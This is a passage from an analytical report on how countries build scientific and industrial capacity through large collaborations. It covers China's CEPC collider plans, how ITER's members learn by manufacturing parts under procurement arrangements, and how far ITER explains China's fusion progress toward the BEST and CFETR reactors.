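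The magnets for the LHC's upgrade probably contributed much less, because an electron ring of this size bends its beams with weak magnets, most of which need no superconductor. Strong superconducting magnets matter more for the proton collider that China hopes to install later in the same tunnel, but IHEP is pursuing a different, iron-based material for those.

The project relies on machines in China for experience with electron accelerators. Lou (2026), in *CEPC规划及与CERN-FCC合作态势*, names two: the existing Beijing collider and a new synchrotron light source that IHEP has just completed. Zhang (2025), in *New Projects in China*, lists several other light sources that China has planned or begun since 2015. Continuing to build accelerators at home reduces an institute's need to learn from machines elsewhere.

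China has also contributed ideas to CERN. Lou, one of the CEPC's leaders, says that CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC) adopted the Chinese scheme for switching between energies. He also says that only about a tenth of the CEPC's key technology still needs development. These are the project's own assessments, but the team has completed technical designs for the accelerator and a detector, according to CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025).

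The Chinese government has not agreed to build the CEPC. In 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which oversees IHEP, left the project out of its proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, told reporters that the academy had preferred a smaller, lower-energy collider (Taipei Times, 2025). She was probably referring to the Super Tau–Charm Facility, which would succeed the Beijing collider.

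In May 2026 CERN's council backed the first stage of the FCC, an electron–positron collider priced at CHF 15.3 billion. CERN has until the end of 2028 to find the money, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). Wang's team was competing with the FCC, but as of December 2026 it hopes to join the project and is adapting its detector design for it. If CERN has not approved the FCC by about 2029, the team will propose the CEPC again in 2030, at an estimated cost of 38 billion yuan.

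### Home funding, laboratories and tasks

Formal membership of CERN seems to have mattered less than the capacity each country already had. Spain was a full member in the 1960s and gained little experimental capacity. India was not a member when it made nearly 1,800 superconducting magnets, and China has designed a rival collider without joining.

Existing laboratories help explain this. RRCAT could turn CERN's specifications into a process a motor factory could follow, and IHEP could use what it learned from foreign colleagues because it ran a collider itself. In 1961 Spain had no comparable institution for particle physics. By 1983 it had a small group with 15 years of experience analysing CERN's data, and the people who had kept that group going helped write the national plan.

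Domestic funding then determined how far the skills could develop. Spain gained many more experimenters when its government paid for their projects, but short-term posts put some of that gain at risk. In China, the academy that paid for new accelerators declined to put forward the largest one, so the country's physicists have a design they cannot yet build.

People's tasks affected which skills they gained. The engineers who tested magnets in Geneva learned procedures and project management. RRCAT's staff went from making a first coil to series production, and Valencia's physicists designed a detector and then had to keep it running, so both groups learned about the failures that occur before a design becomes a working machine.

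Three countries are too few to separate the effects of joining CERN from those of national funding, since governments tend to join international projects in fields they already fund. India's corrector magnets are probably the most convincing single gain, because there is a clear record of what Indian industry could make before the order and what it delivered afterwards.

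## How does building parts for ITER teach a member to build them?

India paid part of its share in the LHC in components, and its laboratories and factories learned to make superconducting magnets in the process. ITER's members contribute nine-tenths of their share as components. They learn mainly by having to deliver parts that work, so each member's gains depend on which parts it agreed to make and how much of the design it had to do itself. Dividing the work has also made the reactor harder to build. Nobody knows exactly how much this has cost, because members do not report what they spend on their parts.

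### From a design to a finished part

The cable for ITER's main magnets, the 18 toroidal field coils, shows how the system works. Factories twist hundreds of niobium-tin and copper strands into a thick rope and slide it into a steel jacket, leaving a channel in the middle for liquid helium.

The ITER Organization designed the cable and released the design to the six members that make it, according to US ITER's *Toroidal Field Coil Conductor* (2026). It signed a procurement arrangement with each member's domestic agency, starting with Japan's in November 2007 and Europe's in December. Each arrangement defines what the agency must deliver and how much credit the member gets. The ITER Organization's annex to an arrangement for American measuring instruments refers to monthly reports, a form for requesting credit and a procedure for making changes.

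The agency then places contracts with firms. Bruker, for example, won a €22.8 million contract to supply Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, with niobium-tin strand from Germany between 2009 and 2014, according to Trinomics' *Study on the impact of the ITER project activities in the EU* (2024).

Before making a difficult part, a firm has to prove its process on prototypes. *ITER Domestic Agencies' General fusion roadmap* (Wang, Lachaise and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of China's work on the first wall, the panels that face the hot gas. Chinese engineers had already qualified their process on a prototype covered in beryllium when the design changed to tungsten, so they had to develop new test pieces and another prototype. The work involves 393 welds, which are hard to make without distorting the metal.

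The domestic agency must ensure that parts meet the specification, while the ITER Organization oversees quality, installs the parts and runs the final tests. In a consultants' evaluation for Fusion for Energy (2026), European suppliers described several rounds of quality review with staff from both bodies.

The finished cable went to Europe and Japan, where other firms wound it into coils, so a late or faulty delivery from one member can hold up a factory in another. The Italian company ASG Superconductors led the consortium that made Europe's winding packs, the superconducting cores of the coils, which are larger than any made before.

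### Why credit does not depend on cost

ITER credits members in its own currency, the ITER unit of account. The ITER Organization explains that manufacturing costs vary widely between countries, and exchange rates, wages and material prices can change a great deal over ten years of construction. Each procurement arrangement therefore has an agreed value in these units, and the member receives that much credit whatever it spends.

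A package worth 10,000 units, or about €15.5 million at the 2010 rate in the ITER Organization's *Money talks*, would earn a member the same credit whether it spent €10 million or €25 million to build it. If credit depended on cost, the member that spent €25 million would appear to have contributed more only because it was less efficient. The agreed values can change, for instance when the project changes a design.

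Members therefore pay for their own failed prototypes and training, and keep any savings. Europe, for example, has probably spent far more on its buildings than it will receive in credit. Farineau (2011), in *ITER Project*, valued Europe's arrangements for buildings and excavation at 377,000 units, or about €580 million. Between 2018 and 2024 alone, Fusion for Energy paid contractors around €1.65 billion for buildings, infrastructure and power supplies, though this figure covers a wider range of work and is in 2024 prices.

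### Detailed drawings or required performance

Farineau distinguishes three kinds of package:

- **Build-to-print:** the ITER Organization provides the detailed design, and the member works out how to manufacture it.
- **Detailed design:** the ITER Organization provides a concept, and the member turns it into a full design.
- **Functional:** the ITER Organization specifies what the system must do, and the member designs it.

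The United States has worked at both ends of this range. It makes cable to the ITER Organization's design, but US ITER is responsible for all the design and engineering of the reactor's cooling water system.

Members mostly learn manufacturing from build-to-print packages. A firm that makes the cable learns to produce long lengths without damaging the strands, but it doesn't have to work out how many strands the magnet needs, so it might be unable to design a cable for a different reactor. Members also learn design from functional packages, because their engineers have to choose between options and show that their choice will work.

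Build-to-print work can still be difficult. One European supplier developed ways of joining unusual metals that only about four or five companies in the world can match. A member's own firms may also not do the hardest part of its package. China is responsible for ITER's neutron monitors, but a French company, Photonis, is helping to make prototypes of the detectors and cables.

Europe gets less of this training than its 45.6% share of the cost suggests. As the host, it has to construct the buildings, and buildings and other infrastructure took 53% of Fusion for Energy's contract payments between 2018 and 2024. The other members' agencies spend almost all their money on fusion technology. In the evaluation for Fusion for Energy, nearly all suppliers of magnets, vessel parts and blanket parts reported that their work required dedicated research or substantial adaptation. Suppliers for the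 buildings had mostly delivered specialised products that needed little change. Only 23 firms gave usable answers for this comparison, but it is consistent with the studies of CERN's suppliers, which found little effect from supplying standard goods.

### Why six members made the same cable

ITER's planners expected governments to choose what they wanted to make, and an early ITER design report included cost estimates to help them choose. According to the ITER Organization, the final division of work reflected both the members' interests and their industrial capacities. Five members are making parts of the blanket, the lining that shields the vessel and magnets, and three are making parts of the divertor, which removes waste from the hot gas. Every member except India helps make the magnets.

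ITER's members presumably accepted the extra cost of dividing the production of its superconducting cable because any country that wants to build a similar reactor will need such cable. The United States made 8% of ITER's cable, a little more than one coil needs. By June 2011 China, Japan and Russia had each set up a production line to put the cable into its jacket, and Europe and the United States were starting theirs. South Korea was negotiating with Japan instead. Each line needs equipment, trained workers and tests, so one or two lines would probably have been cheaper.

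Splitting production of the strand inside the cable among several factories made more economic sense, because the project needed far more strand than the world was producing. The members also learned from each other. Wang and colleagues describe annual meetings where people involved in making conductors share experience and lessons, which would be less useful if only one factory made the conductors.

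The allocation of packages largely determined what each member could learn from making parts. India had no share in the magnets but gained experience elsewhere, including on the cryostat, the vacuum chamber that encloses the reactor. The allocation could also change. Under a 2009 arrangement, Europe was to make seven of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors, but it now makes five and South Korea four. Under the treaty, ITER's council can reallocate packages only if the members concerned agree.

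### What members must share and what firms can keep

A member that never made a part still has rights to some of the knowledge behind it. The table summarises the rules in the treaty's annex on intellectual property, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces. The rules for earlier knowledge apply when ITER needs that knowledge and it is part of a delivered item.

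| Type of knowledge | For other members' public fusion research | For commercial fusion | Outside fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions from ITER work | free licence | licence on terms no worse than others get | sharing encouraged |
| Earlier patents and designs | free licence | best efforts to license or supply the part | sharing encouraged |
| Earlier trade secrets | best efforts to sell a licence or the part | best efforts to license or supply the part | sharing encouraged |

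A firm that wants to protect knowledge it already has must declare it before winning the contract. It can't later cite trade secrets as a reason to mark its reports confidential, according to *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013). *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a database where agencies and contractors record what they own and what they have invented, so that other members can find it and ask for a licence.

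Members keep their licences even if they leave ITER. However, the treaty doesn't require anyone to transfer technology when national export controls forbid it, so a government could still block some transfers.

Many European contractors told the evaluators that they found the rules restrictive. But the annex covers only documented know-how, so the rules give other members less than they may seem to. A member can obtain a welding procedure under licence, for example, but it would still have to train its own welders to tell when a joint is going wrong, and they would probably spoil some parts first.

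The evaluation suggests that much of what suppliers learn never becomes a patent or other formal intellectual property. Of the 61 suppliers that answered a survey, 77% reported better technical know-how, but only 7% had developed new patents, trademarks or copyrights. Sharing documents therefore probably passes on only a modest part of what the firms learn.

### Defects and delay

In late 2022 ITER acknowledged defects in two of its main components. Corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, the panels that keep heat away from the cold magnets. The edges of some vacuum vessel sectors also did not match the specified shape, which would have made them hard to weld together. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ITER postponed its deadlines after finding these defects.

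The project was already late when the defects became public. Its 2010 plan scheduled the first test for November 2019 and operation with deuterium and tritium for March 2027. The date for deuterium-tritium operation had already slipped to 2035, and is now 2039. The repairs can therefore explain at most four of the twelve years of delay. Other problems probably contributed to those four years, and to the €5 billion that Barabaschi gave as the cost of the latest delay.

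In October 2025, Barabaschi said that India's help in repairing the thermal shields had allowed ITER to recover some of the lost time, according to the ITER Organization's *Delegation on site for “India Fusion Day”*.

Dividing the work among members may not have caused the defects. South Korea alone was responsible for supplying the thermal shields, so the cracked pipes did not result from splitting a component between members. Splitting the work is more of a problem for the vacuum vessel, because sectors made in Europe and South Korea have to fit together in a ring.

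Division also slows decisions. European suppliers told the evaluators that even small decisions took a long time, apparently because it was unclear who could make them. They also complained about heavy documentation, although nuclear safety rules require some of it.

ITER is now trying to combine its staff with those of the domestic agencies in one project team. It may also take over some of Fusion for Energy's contracts, which would open them to firms worldwide. This could speed up construction, but Europe would have less control over which firms get the work and the experience.

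### What European evaluations found

The consultancies CSIL, Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics carried out the 2026 evaluation. They used a model of the European economy that follows spending from contractors to their suppliers and to the shops where employees spend their wages. They ran the model with and without Fusion for Energy's spending, which was €5.62 billion between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how the estimated benefit depends on what would otherwise have happened to the money. A job-year is one job for one year.

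| Alternative use of the money | Added value, 2018–24 | Job-years, 2018–24 | Added value, 2025–39 | Job-years, 2025–39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments save it | +€5.95bn | +39,000 | +€9.88bn | +67,400 |
| Governments cut taxes | +€3.95bn | +16,800 | +€3.67bn | +8,500 |
| Governments invest it across the economy | +€0.37bn | +5,500 | −€0.99bn | −12,700 |

Fusion for Energy's *Europe’s economy benefits from F4E activities according to new study* leads with the figures for 2018 to 2024 in the first row. These are the least useful for judging ITER, because almost any large spending programme appears beneficial when the alternative is not spending the money. When the alternative is general investment, the benefit for 2018 to 2024 is 94% smaller, and the forecast for later years is slightly negative.

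None of these figures measures national capacity. The evaluators acknowledge that the model leaves out new businesses and technologies that might result from the work. According to Trinomics' *What are the impacts of EU spending on ITER*, an earlier study of more than €2.2 billion of spending up to mid-2017 also found benefits for jobs and economic output, as well as successful spin-offs. The evaluators found its forecasts broadly consistent with their own.

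The survey of suppliers comes closer to measuring capacity. Besides better know-how, 39% of firms reported new products or services for fusion, and 25% reported them for other fields. As with CERN, the most common market benefit was reputation, which 80% mentioned. However, only 23% of the 266 firms the evaluators contacted replied, and 16% of respondents reported financial losses.

The evaluators also matched suppliers with similar firms that had no contract and compared the two groups over time. Employment at 53 suppliers rose by about 10% relative to the matched firms within two years of signing. The effects on turnover and total assets were not statistically significant.

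This does not show that turnover stayed the same. The figures labelled as standard errors in the evaluators' table match the stated significance levels only if they are p-values. If so, the estimated effect on turnover was about 13%, with a p-value of 0.14, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. Two years is also a short time, since an effect on patents took at least three years to appear among CERN's suppliers. As with those suppliers, selection may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

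Any gains are also concentrated in a few countries. French firms received about 60% of contract payments, Italian firms 20% and Spanish firms 13%. German firms received 3.5%, although Germany accounts for about a third of the European Union's industrial output. Fusion for Energy has no rule like CERN's to correct this imbalance, because it prioritizes value for money.

### Is the extra cost worth it?

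Supporters can argue that ITER has to do more than produce one working reactor, because if it bought every part from the cheapest factory, most members would have no firms able to build the next one. Barabaschi describes ITER as a "breeding ground" for skills that members can use in their national programmes. The evaluators consider European firms global leaders in vacuum vessels, and report that ITER has already led to more work for them. Other suppliers have found customers in nuclear fission, medicine and aerospace. These judgements rely heavily on interviews with the suppliers, but the specialised skills are real and some would be hard to acquire any other way.

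The argument against this approach is that several members have paid to learn the same thing and may not use it. Europe has no project of ITER's size to follow it, and a demonstration power plant may be ten years or more away, so firms could lose their trained workers in the meantime. The technology is also changing. Some private fusion companies use newer superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and although European companies are good at making magnets, firms elsewhere make most of these superconductors.

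Paying for ITER can also weaken a member's research at home, even as its firms gain manufacturing experience. In its budget request for 2014, the US Department of Energy asked for $225 million for ITER, more than double the 2012 amount. It proposed cutting domestic fusion research from $288 million to $233 million and closing one of the country's three experimental tokamaks, according to Physics Today's *Cost increases at fusion project going critical*.

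No one can calculate how much dividing the work adds to ITER's cost. Members use different methods to price their components and do not report the results to the ITER Organization, according to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE’s cost estimate of fusion project*. The extra cost is easiest to justify for a member that plans to build its own reactor soon, because the same workers and machines can be used for it. It is much harder to justify for a production line that makes cable for one coil and has no customers afterward.

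## What did China gain from ITER?

China's clearest gain from ITER is that its industry can now make large quantities of niobium-tin, the superconductor in ITER's strongest magnets. But China had experience with superconducting tokamaks before it joined, and its government has since spent heavily on fusion at home. ITER explains only part of China's progress toward a reactor of its own, which should burn deuterium and tritium around 2030, nine years before ITER.

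### What China could already do

A tokamak with superconducting magnets can hold its plasma, the hot gas inside its ring-shaped chamber, for much longer than one with copper magnets, which heat up. The Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei (ASIPP), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, acquired the Soviet tokamak T-7 in 1991 and had rebuilt it as HT-7 by 1994. That made China the fourth country with a superconducting tokamak, according to *Overview of China’s Fusion Magnet Technology Based on the Superconducting Tokamak Strategy* (2026), a review by researchers in Hefei.

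In 2003, the year China joined the ITER negotiations, HT-7 set a world record by holding a hot plasma for almost 64 seconds. ASIPP was already working on HT-7's successor, EAST, and finished it in 2006, the year the members signed the ITER treaty. EAST was the first tokamak of its shape whose main magnets were all superconducting.

Some Chinese scientists thought their country was too weak in fusion to benefit from ITER. Caixin's *Experimental International Reactor Powers China's Dreams of Limitless Energy* (2020) quotes a letter in which several academicians asked the country's leaders, "What can elementary school students learn by going to college?" Huo Yuping, a physicist who favoured joining, replied that the cost of joining would only rise. The government then expected ITER to cost China 5 billion yuan, and Huo pressed it to spend the same amount on fusion research at home.

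The group in Hefei had already run superconducting magnets for years, so it had people who could understand ITER's designs and knew what tended to go wrong. The academicians underestimated this group, though they may have been right about Chinese fusion research as a whole.

### Supports, feeders and wall panels

China agreed to supply ITER under 18 procurement arrangements. By December 2024 it had received 68.51% of the credit due to it and had made and delivered everything under seven of them, according to Wang (2025), in *Fusion Development in China*. More than 30 main suppliers and nearly 100 subcontractors have taken part.

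ASIPP and the Southwestern Institute of Physics (SWIP) in Chengdu lead much of the work. SWIP has studied fusion since 1965, belongs to the state nuclear company CNNC and employs more than 2,000 people. It is responsible for nine of the packages (Zhong, 2026, *Introduction of Fusion Research Activities at SWIP*).

The magnet supports China made for ITER have to withstand loads of up to 20,000 tonnes at very low temperatures. The Southwestern Institute of Physics needed eight years to produce the first batch, according to Yang and Luo's *China delivers first batch of crucial parts to int'l fusion power project*. It delivered the last supports in November 2023.

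ASIPP made the magnet feeders, which carry electricity and coolant to the magnets, return control signals and safely release the magnets' stored energy in an emergency. There are 31 sets, weighing about 1,600 tonnes altogether. Xinhua's *China Delivers Key Components for World's Largest "Artificial Sun"* (2025) calls the feeders the most complex of China's packages and reports that ASIPP shipped the last of the very large parts in April 2025. In Fusion for Energy's *F4E Director cuts the ribbon of ITER Poloidal Field coil feeder*, Johannes Schwemmer, then director of Europe's domestic agency, describes the first feeder as "a very difficult component with a lot of new technologies". He was a guest at the ceremony and would be expected to praise the work, but the feeders do contain high-temperature superconductors, which few factories had used at that scale.

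SWIP has years of work left on the parts that face the plasma. It signed a contract for 57 tungsten-covered wall panels only in December 2025, and ITER approved the manufacturing process in June 2026. China has delivered 48 shield blocks, which sit behind the panels, and plans to deliver the rest in 2027. To check the blocks for leaks, SWIP developed a hot helium test that in 2023 became the first international (ISO) standard for fusion technology.

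### From imported to Chinese wire

China's ability to work with niobium-tin is well documented both before and after its ITER contract. EAST's coils use niobium-titanium, a tough alloy that is fairly easy to draw into wire but stops superconducting in very strong magnetic fields. ITER's toroidal field coils need niobium-tin, which works in stronger fields but is brittle. Manufacturers form the compound by heating the wire to about 650°C, after which even a slight bend can damage it.

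ASIPP made its first sample of ITER's toroidal field cable in 2008, using methods it had developed for EAST. Chinese companies twisted the cable and made the steel tube around it, and ASIPP assembled them. The sample performed very well in tests in Switzerland, so China could already make a good cable from niobium-tin. But it relied on an American manufacturer, OST, for the niobium-tin strand, according to ITER's *ASIPP successfully qualified first toroidal field conductor sample*.

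Western Superconducting Technologies, a company in Xi'an, then took over making the niobium-tin strand. It shipped the last of an order of about 35 tonnes in September 2015, according to ITER's *China completes niobium-tin strand production* (2015). The order was more than twice the world's yearly output before ITER. The company also made about 65% of the niobium-titanium strand for the poloidal field coils, another set of ITER magnets, which shape the plasma and keep it in place.

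In ITER's *China completes its superconducting strand program* (2017), Arnaud Devred, a magnet specialist at the ITER Organization, recalls early difficulties "because everything was new", including the workshops, the equipment and the staff. ITER credits the long qualification process and close contact with other strand makers for bringing the Chinese industry up to "world-class status". ITER made this judgment in an article celebrating the end of the work. China also made only 7.5% of the strand for the toroidal field coils, so firms in other countries gained more experience. Even so, a company new to the work delivered a difficult material on an industrial scale within seven years of the contract. The company would probably have taken much longer without ITER, because nobody else in China needed so much niobium-tin at the time.

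### A 400-tonne coil for Europe

ITER's members mostly hire their own firms and institutes, so an order from another member is a better test of skill than a domestic one. In 2013, Europe hired the Chinese institute ASIPP to make one of the five poloidal field coils it owed ITER. ASIPP finished the 400-tonne coil, which is about 10 metres across, in September 2019, according to Xinhua's *China participates in global cooperation for unlimited, clean fusion energy* (2019).

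Europe probably would not have ordered a vital magnet from a supplier it considered incapable, though price may have influenced its choice. The coil uses niobium-titanium, as EAST's coils do, so ASIPP was applying a familiar technology on a much larger scale. Europe's order is therefore evidence that ASIPP was already good at making magnets and that ITER gave it a chance to improve.

The ITER Organization has also hired Chinese institutes and companies directly. A Chinese consortium that includes ASIPP and SWIP has been assembling the reactor with France's Framatome and Italy's SIMIC since 2019. SWIP lists four more assembly contracts between 2024 and 2026. It also leads a group that will supply 27 power units for coils inside the vessel. In 2026 SWIP and a Chinese construction company won a competitive bid to design and build a system that coats the reactor's walls with boron, according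 to China Daily's *Chinese researchers achieve technological chain integration in ITER's wall treatment* (2026).

ITER has kept hiring Chinese teams after seeing their work, which suggests their work is good. China may learn more from assembly than from making parts, because its engineers see how components from all seven members fit together.

### CRAFT, BEST and CFETR

China began planning its own large reactor in 2011, long before ITER was ready to operate. It first named the project the China Fusion Engineering Test Reactor (CFETR), then replaced "Test" with "Demonstration" (CFEDR). The reactor would be slightly larger than ITER and would generate electricity. The table shows the status of CFEDR and China's other main fusion projects.

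| Facility | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EAST, Hefei | hold a hot plasma for long periods | running since 2006; reached 1,066 seconds in January 2025 |
| HL-3, Chengdu | reach high temperatures and currents | running since 2020; passed 100 million °C in 2025 |
| CRAFT, Hefei | develop and test parts for CFETR | two large magnets passed their tests in June |
| BEST, Hefei | burn deuterium and tritium and produce net energy | assembly more than half finished; completion due by the end of 2027 |
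| CFETR | supply electricity to the grid | not yet under construction |

CRAFT is a research centre with 20 facilities. It cost about $570 million, and construction began in 2019, according to Harding's *All In On Fusion*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In June 2026 ASIPP finished testing a full-size toroidal field coil there and a smaller coil made of high-temperature superconductor. Xinhua's *China's "artificial sun" project achieves new engineering milestone* (2026) states that China developed all the critical technologies itself. The steel, insulation and superconducting wire in the larger coil came from China, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

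The next table compares the larger coil with its ITER counterpart. The ITER and peak-field figures come from the Hefei review.

| | ITER toroidal field coil | CRAFT prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 17 × 9 m | 21 × 12 m |
| Weight | 330–360 tonnes | 582 tonnes |
| Peak magnetic field | 11.8 tesla | 14.5 tesla (design) |
| Coils needed for one reactor | 18 | 16 |

The coil is a product of both ITER and later Chinese research. Chinese engineers had made some of the cable for ITER's toroidal field coils and wound the large coil for Europe, and the ITER treaty lets them use other members' ITER inventions in public research. The review describes the conductor in an earlier Chinese test coil as "ITER-derived". But Europe and Japan made all of ITER's complete toroidal field coils, so Chinese engineers had to work out for themselves how to wind and heat-treat a niobium-tin coil of this size. The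 review also reports that their strand carries more than 2,000 amperes per square millimetre in a 12-tesla field, compared with about 750 for ITER's.

BEST is a smaller tokamak that China began building in 2023. Xinhua reported from Hefei that four sections of its vacuum vessel were in place by 1 October 2026 and that the first of its toroidal field magnets had passed all its tests. Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026) reports that workers have begun fitting the vessel, thermal shield and magnets inside one another. China wants BEST to generate electricity from deuterium and tritium around 2030, so its designers cannot wait for ITER's results, but they can use ITER's design and the experience of building it.

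CFETR has made less progress. In 2020, Caixin reported that China planned to start building it in 2021. In November 2025 it was still in design and preliminary evaluation, according to China Daily. Nuclear Engineering International now expects construction to begin in the late 2020s and the reactor to supply electricity by 2035, which would leave less than ten years to build and start a machine larger than ITER.

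### Firms that worked on both

Shanghai Electric's *Pioneering Nuclear Fusion Energy Innovation for Two Decades* (2025) announces two deliveries. The company and ASIPP made the steel case for CRAFT's large coil, which weighs about 400 tonnes and is more than 1.2 times the size of an ITER coil case. They also made a vessel in which ITER can test its magnets at low temperature before installing them. The vessel took 11 months to make and reached France in October 2025.

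Shanghai Electric delivered that vessel and CRAFT's case at about the same time, so it could hardly have learned to make the case from making the vessel. The company had also worked on EAST and two older Chinese tokamaks. It seems to have learned fusion work mainly through Chinese projects, and ITER was a later customer.

Western Superconducting, by contrast, set up its strand production for ITER. Wang lists it among the firms that have gained recognition through ITER work. It also had an obvious second market for its niobium-titanium, which hospital MRI scanners use too. However, ITER's accounts of the company's work don't report any medical sales, so they can't show whether the contract helped it win such customers.

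SWIP provides better evidence of products outside fusion. It sells equipment that coats cutting tools to make them last longer, and its customers include the aerospace and car industries. It has also built a plasma furnace, now in use at a nuclear plant in Hainan, that melts low-level radioactive waste. Zhong presents both as applications of fusion technology but does not link either to ITER, and SWIP had been working with plasmas for decades before ITER began.

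### Who went to France, and who came back

At first China sent few people to ITER. PPPL's *China to Accelerate Training of Fusion Personnel* (2011) reports that China had 21 people there in 2011 and supplied about 5% of the project's scientists. A few years later Chinese people still made up only 4% of the staff, although China was paying 9% of the cost. Chen's *Chinese scientists claim EU snub over jobs on nuclear fusion project* quotes an ASIPP scientist who called discrimination against Chinese applicants "an open secret". The low share alone does not prove discrimination, since few Chinese engineers may have applied.

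By the end of 2025, China's share of ITER's staff matched its share of the project's cost. ITER's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026) counts 100 Chinese employees out of 1,092, or 9.2%. Chinese institutes had lent the project another 15 people.

ITER's report does not cover people's careers after they leave, so it cannot show how many Chinese engineers went home to lead national projects. The careers of a few senior people suggest that experience has spread mainly within China. Qin Jinggang was responsible for ITER's superconducting cables at ASIPP in 2019. He is now the institute's deputy director and helps lead work on the CRAFT magnets. His ITER work was in Hefei, so he did not need to move to France for it.

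Luo Delong took part in the negotiations that brought China into ITER and set up its domestic agency, then moved to France in 2023 as a deputy director-general, according to ITER (2023). Wang Min joined the negotiations in 2004 and the agency in 2008, and is now one of its deputy heads. The agency manages China's domestic fusion research as well as its ITER contracts, so its officials can apply what they learn in one to the other.

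China has trained far more people at home than at ITER. In 2011 the government announced a plan to train 2,000 fusion specialists within ten years, as ITER's *Chinese Government to train 2,000 fusion experts* (2011) reports. Harding cites estimates that China now has thousands of doctoral students in fusion, while the United States has hundreds. The roughly 100 Chinese employees in France are a small part of this workforce, although they may know more than anyone else in it about assembling a large reactor.

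### How much did ITER cause?

People who work on ITER tend to think it taught China a lot. Deccan Herald's *Clean limitless energy exists* reports that Richard Pitts, an ITER physicist who has visited China's BEST tokamak several times, believes China learned a great deal from ITER and is now applying it. Duan Xuru, CNNC's chief fusion expert, also credits ITER with greatly improving Chinese research. In Global Times' *International cooperation boosts China's competitiveness in controlled nuclear fusion* (2024), he lists gains in building tokamaks, making reactor parts and managing large projects.

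If ITER were the main cause, China should be strongest in the technologies it supplied and weaker in others. This is partly true. China supplied superconductors and now makes excellent ones. It does not supply ITER's gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves, and its own are still well behind. But Shanghai Electric's coil case and a new steel that ASIPP spent 12 years developing do not fit this pattern. Harding reports that the steel can withstand magnetic fields almost twice as strong as ITER's steel can.

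ITER membership alone does not lead a country to build its own reactors. Other members had opportunities similar to China's. The United States pays the same share of ITER as China, has the same rights to its inventions and made slightly more of the toroidal field cable. Yet it has no public project like BEST, and its Department of Energy has dropped a plan to lead construction of a pilot power plant because it expects private companies to lead instead.

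Alternatively, China may have become a good ITER supplier because it already had a strong programme of its own. This explanation is convincing for the coil that Europe ordered and for the first cable sample, since ITER states that ASIPP based its cable on EAST's technology. It does not explain the niobium-tin strand, which China had to import in 2008.

State money probably explains most of the recent growth. China Fusion Energy, a state-owned company founded in July 2025, began with pledges of $2.1 billion (about 15 billion yuan). That is about three times what China originally expected to pay for ITER, though prices have risen since then. NeoFusion, a company backed by the province where BEST is being built, has raised another $2 billion since 2023. Harding puts China's annual public spending on fusion at $1.5 billion, nearly twice the American figure.

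Money helps explain why China could start BEST in 2023 and expect to finish it four years later, but not where the skills came from. Western Superconducting had finished its niobium-tin order by 2015. CRAFT began in 2019, and its large coil took six years to make. China already had factories and engineers able to use the money by the time the largest sums arrived.

China's fusion capacity most likely came from a combination of three things. Its own programme gave it people who could learn from ITER, ITER gave them large orders for things they had not made before, and state money later let them use those skills on a much larger scale. Without ITER, China would probably still have learned to produce niobium-tin, because CFETR needs it, but years later and perhaps with more mistakes. Nobody can measure that delay, because there is no comparable country outside ITER.

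Chinese accounts differ on how much credit ITER deserves. Duan praises it, but an article published by the trade promotion body CCPIT attributes China's contributions to ITER to "domestic innovation". The Hefei review seems inconsistent: its summary describes a path from EAST through ITER to CFETR, but its conclusion credits a path from HT-7 through EAST to CFETR and leaves ITER out. These differences may be as much political as technical, since officials who run the ITER programme have to justify its cost, while China's leaders want the country to be self-reliant in technology. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, regards the fusion programme as part of that push.

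### Where China still trails

China's tokamaks have set records for how long they can hold a plasma, but they are further behind on the measure that best shows how close a machine is to producing net energy. This is the triple product:

triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

One measure of a tokamak's performance is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and its confinement time, which is how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. HL-3's best result, from 2025, is 0.67 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³. A deuterium-tritium plasma needs roughly 30 × 10²⁰ to keep itself burning, about 45 times as much. Harding notes that the best foreign tokamaks have done better than China's.

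China also has little experience running tokamaks on deuterium-tritium fuel. Zhong describes deuterium-tritium experiments as HL-3's next key mission, whereas American and European researchers ran them in the 1990s. BEST's operators will therefore have to learn to handle radioactive tritium while starting up a new type of machine.

SWIP's own gyrotron has produced 515 kilowatts for about one second. ITER's gyrotrons have to produce about twice that power at a higher frequency. India's agency reported, at the forum where Wang spoke, that it had run one at this level for 1,000 seconds. China can use imported gyrotrons in the meantime, but that would leave its programme exposed to export controls.

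China is strong in magnets but does not lead in every area. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building its SPARC reactor entirely around high-temperature superconductors, which allow stronger fields and a smaller machine. CFETR would use them only in part. The Hefei review admits that if SPARC succeeds, China will have to reconsider how much it relies on older superconductors. Researchers everywhere still struggle to make kilometres of uniform high-temperature tape and to detect quickly enough when part of a magnet stops superconducting and starts to heat up.

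China is catching up in this area too. In 2025 Energy Singularity, a company in Shanghai, published details of a magnet very similar to Commonwealth's. Dennis Whyte, a Commonwealth co-founder, was impressed by how quickly the company had found the suppliers and manufacturing skill to build it. Harding also reports that some unnamed people have described BEST as a copy of Commonwealth's design. If they are right, American research that Commonwealth published may have helped China's newest reactor as much as ITER did.

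### Did ITER help a competitor?

Many people in American government and industry now see fusion as a contest with China. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California fears that the United States will find a workable design first, but that China will build it at scale first. Asia Times reports that some experts want Europe to side with the United States to keep China from controlling a potentially limitless power source. In 2025 the Department of Energy discouraged American scientists from attending a major fusion conference in Chengdu, according to three researchers.

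These critics mostly worry about future cooperation, but Pitts's account supports their view of past cooperation. ITER helped China learn to make large magnets, and China is now using those skills in a reactor that could start before ITER does. The other members also paid for part of that training, since Europe ordered a coil from ASIPP and the ITER Organization pays Chinese teams to assemble the machine.

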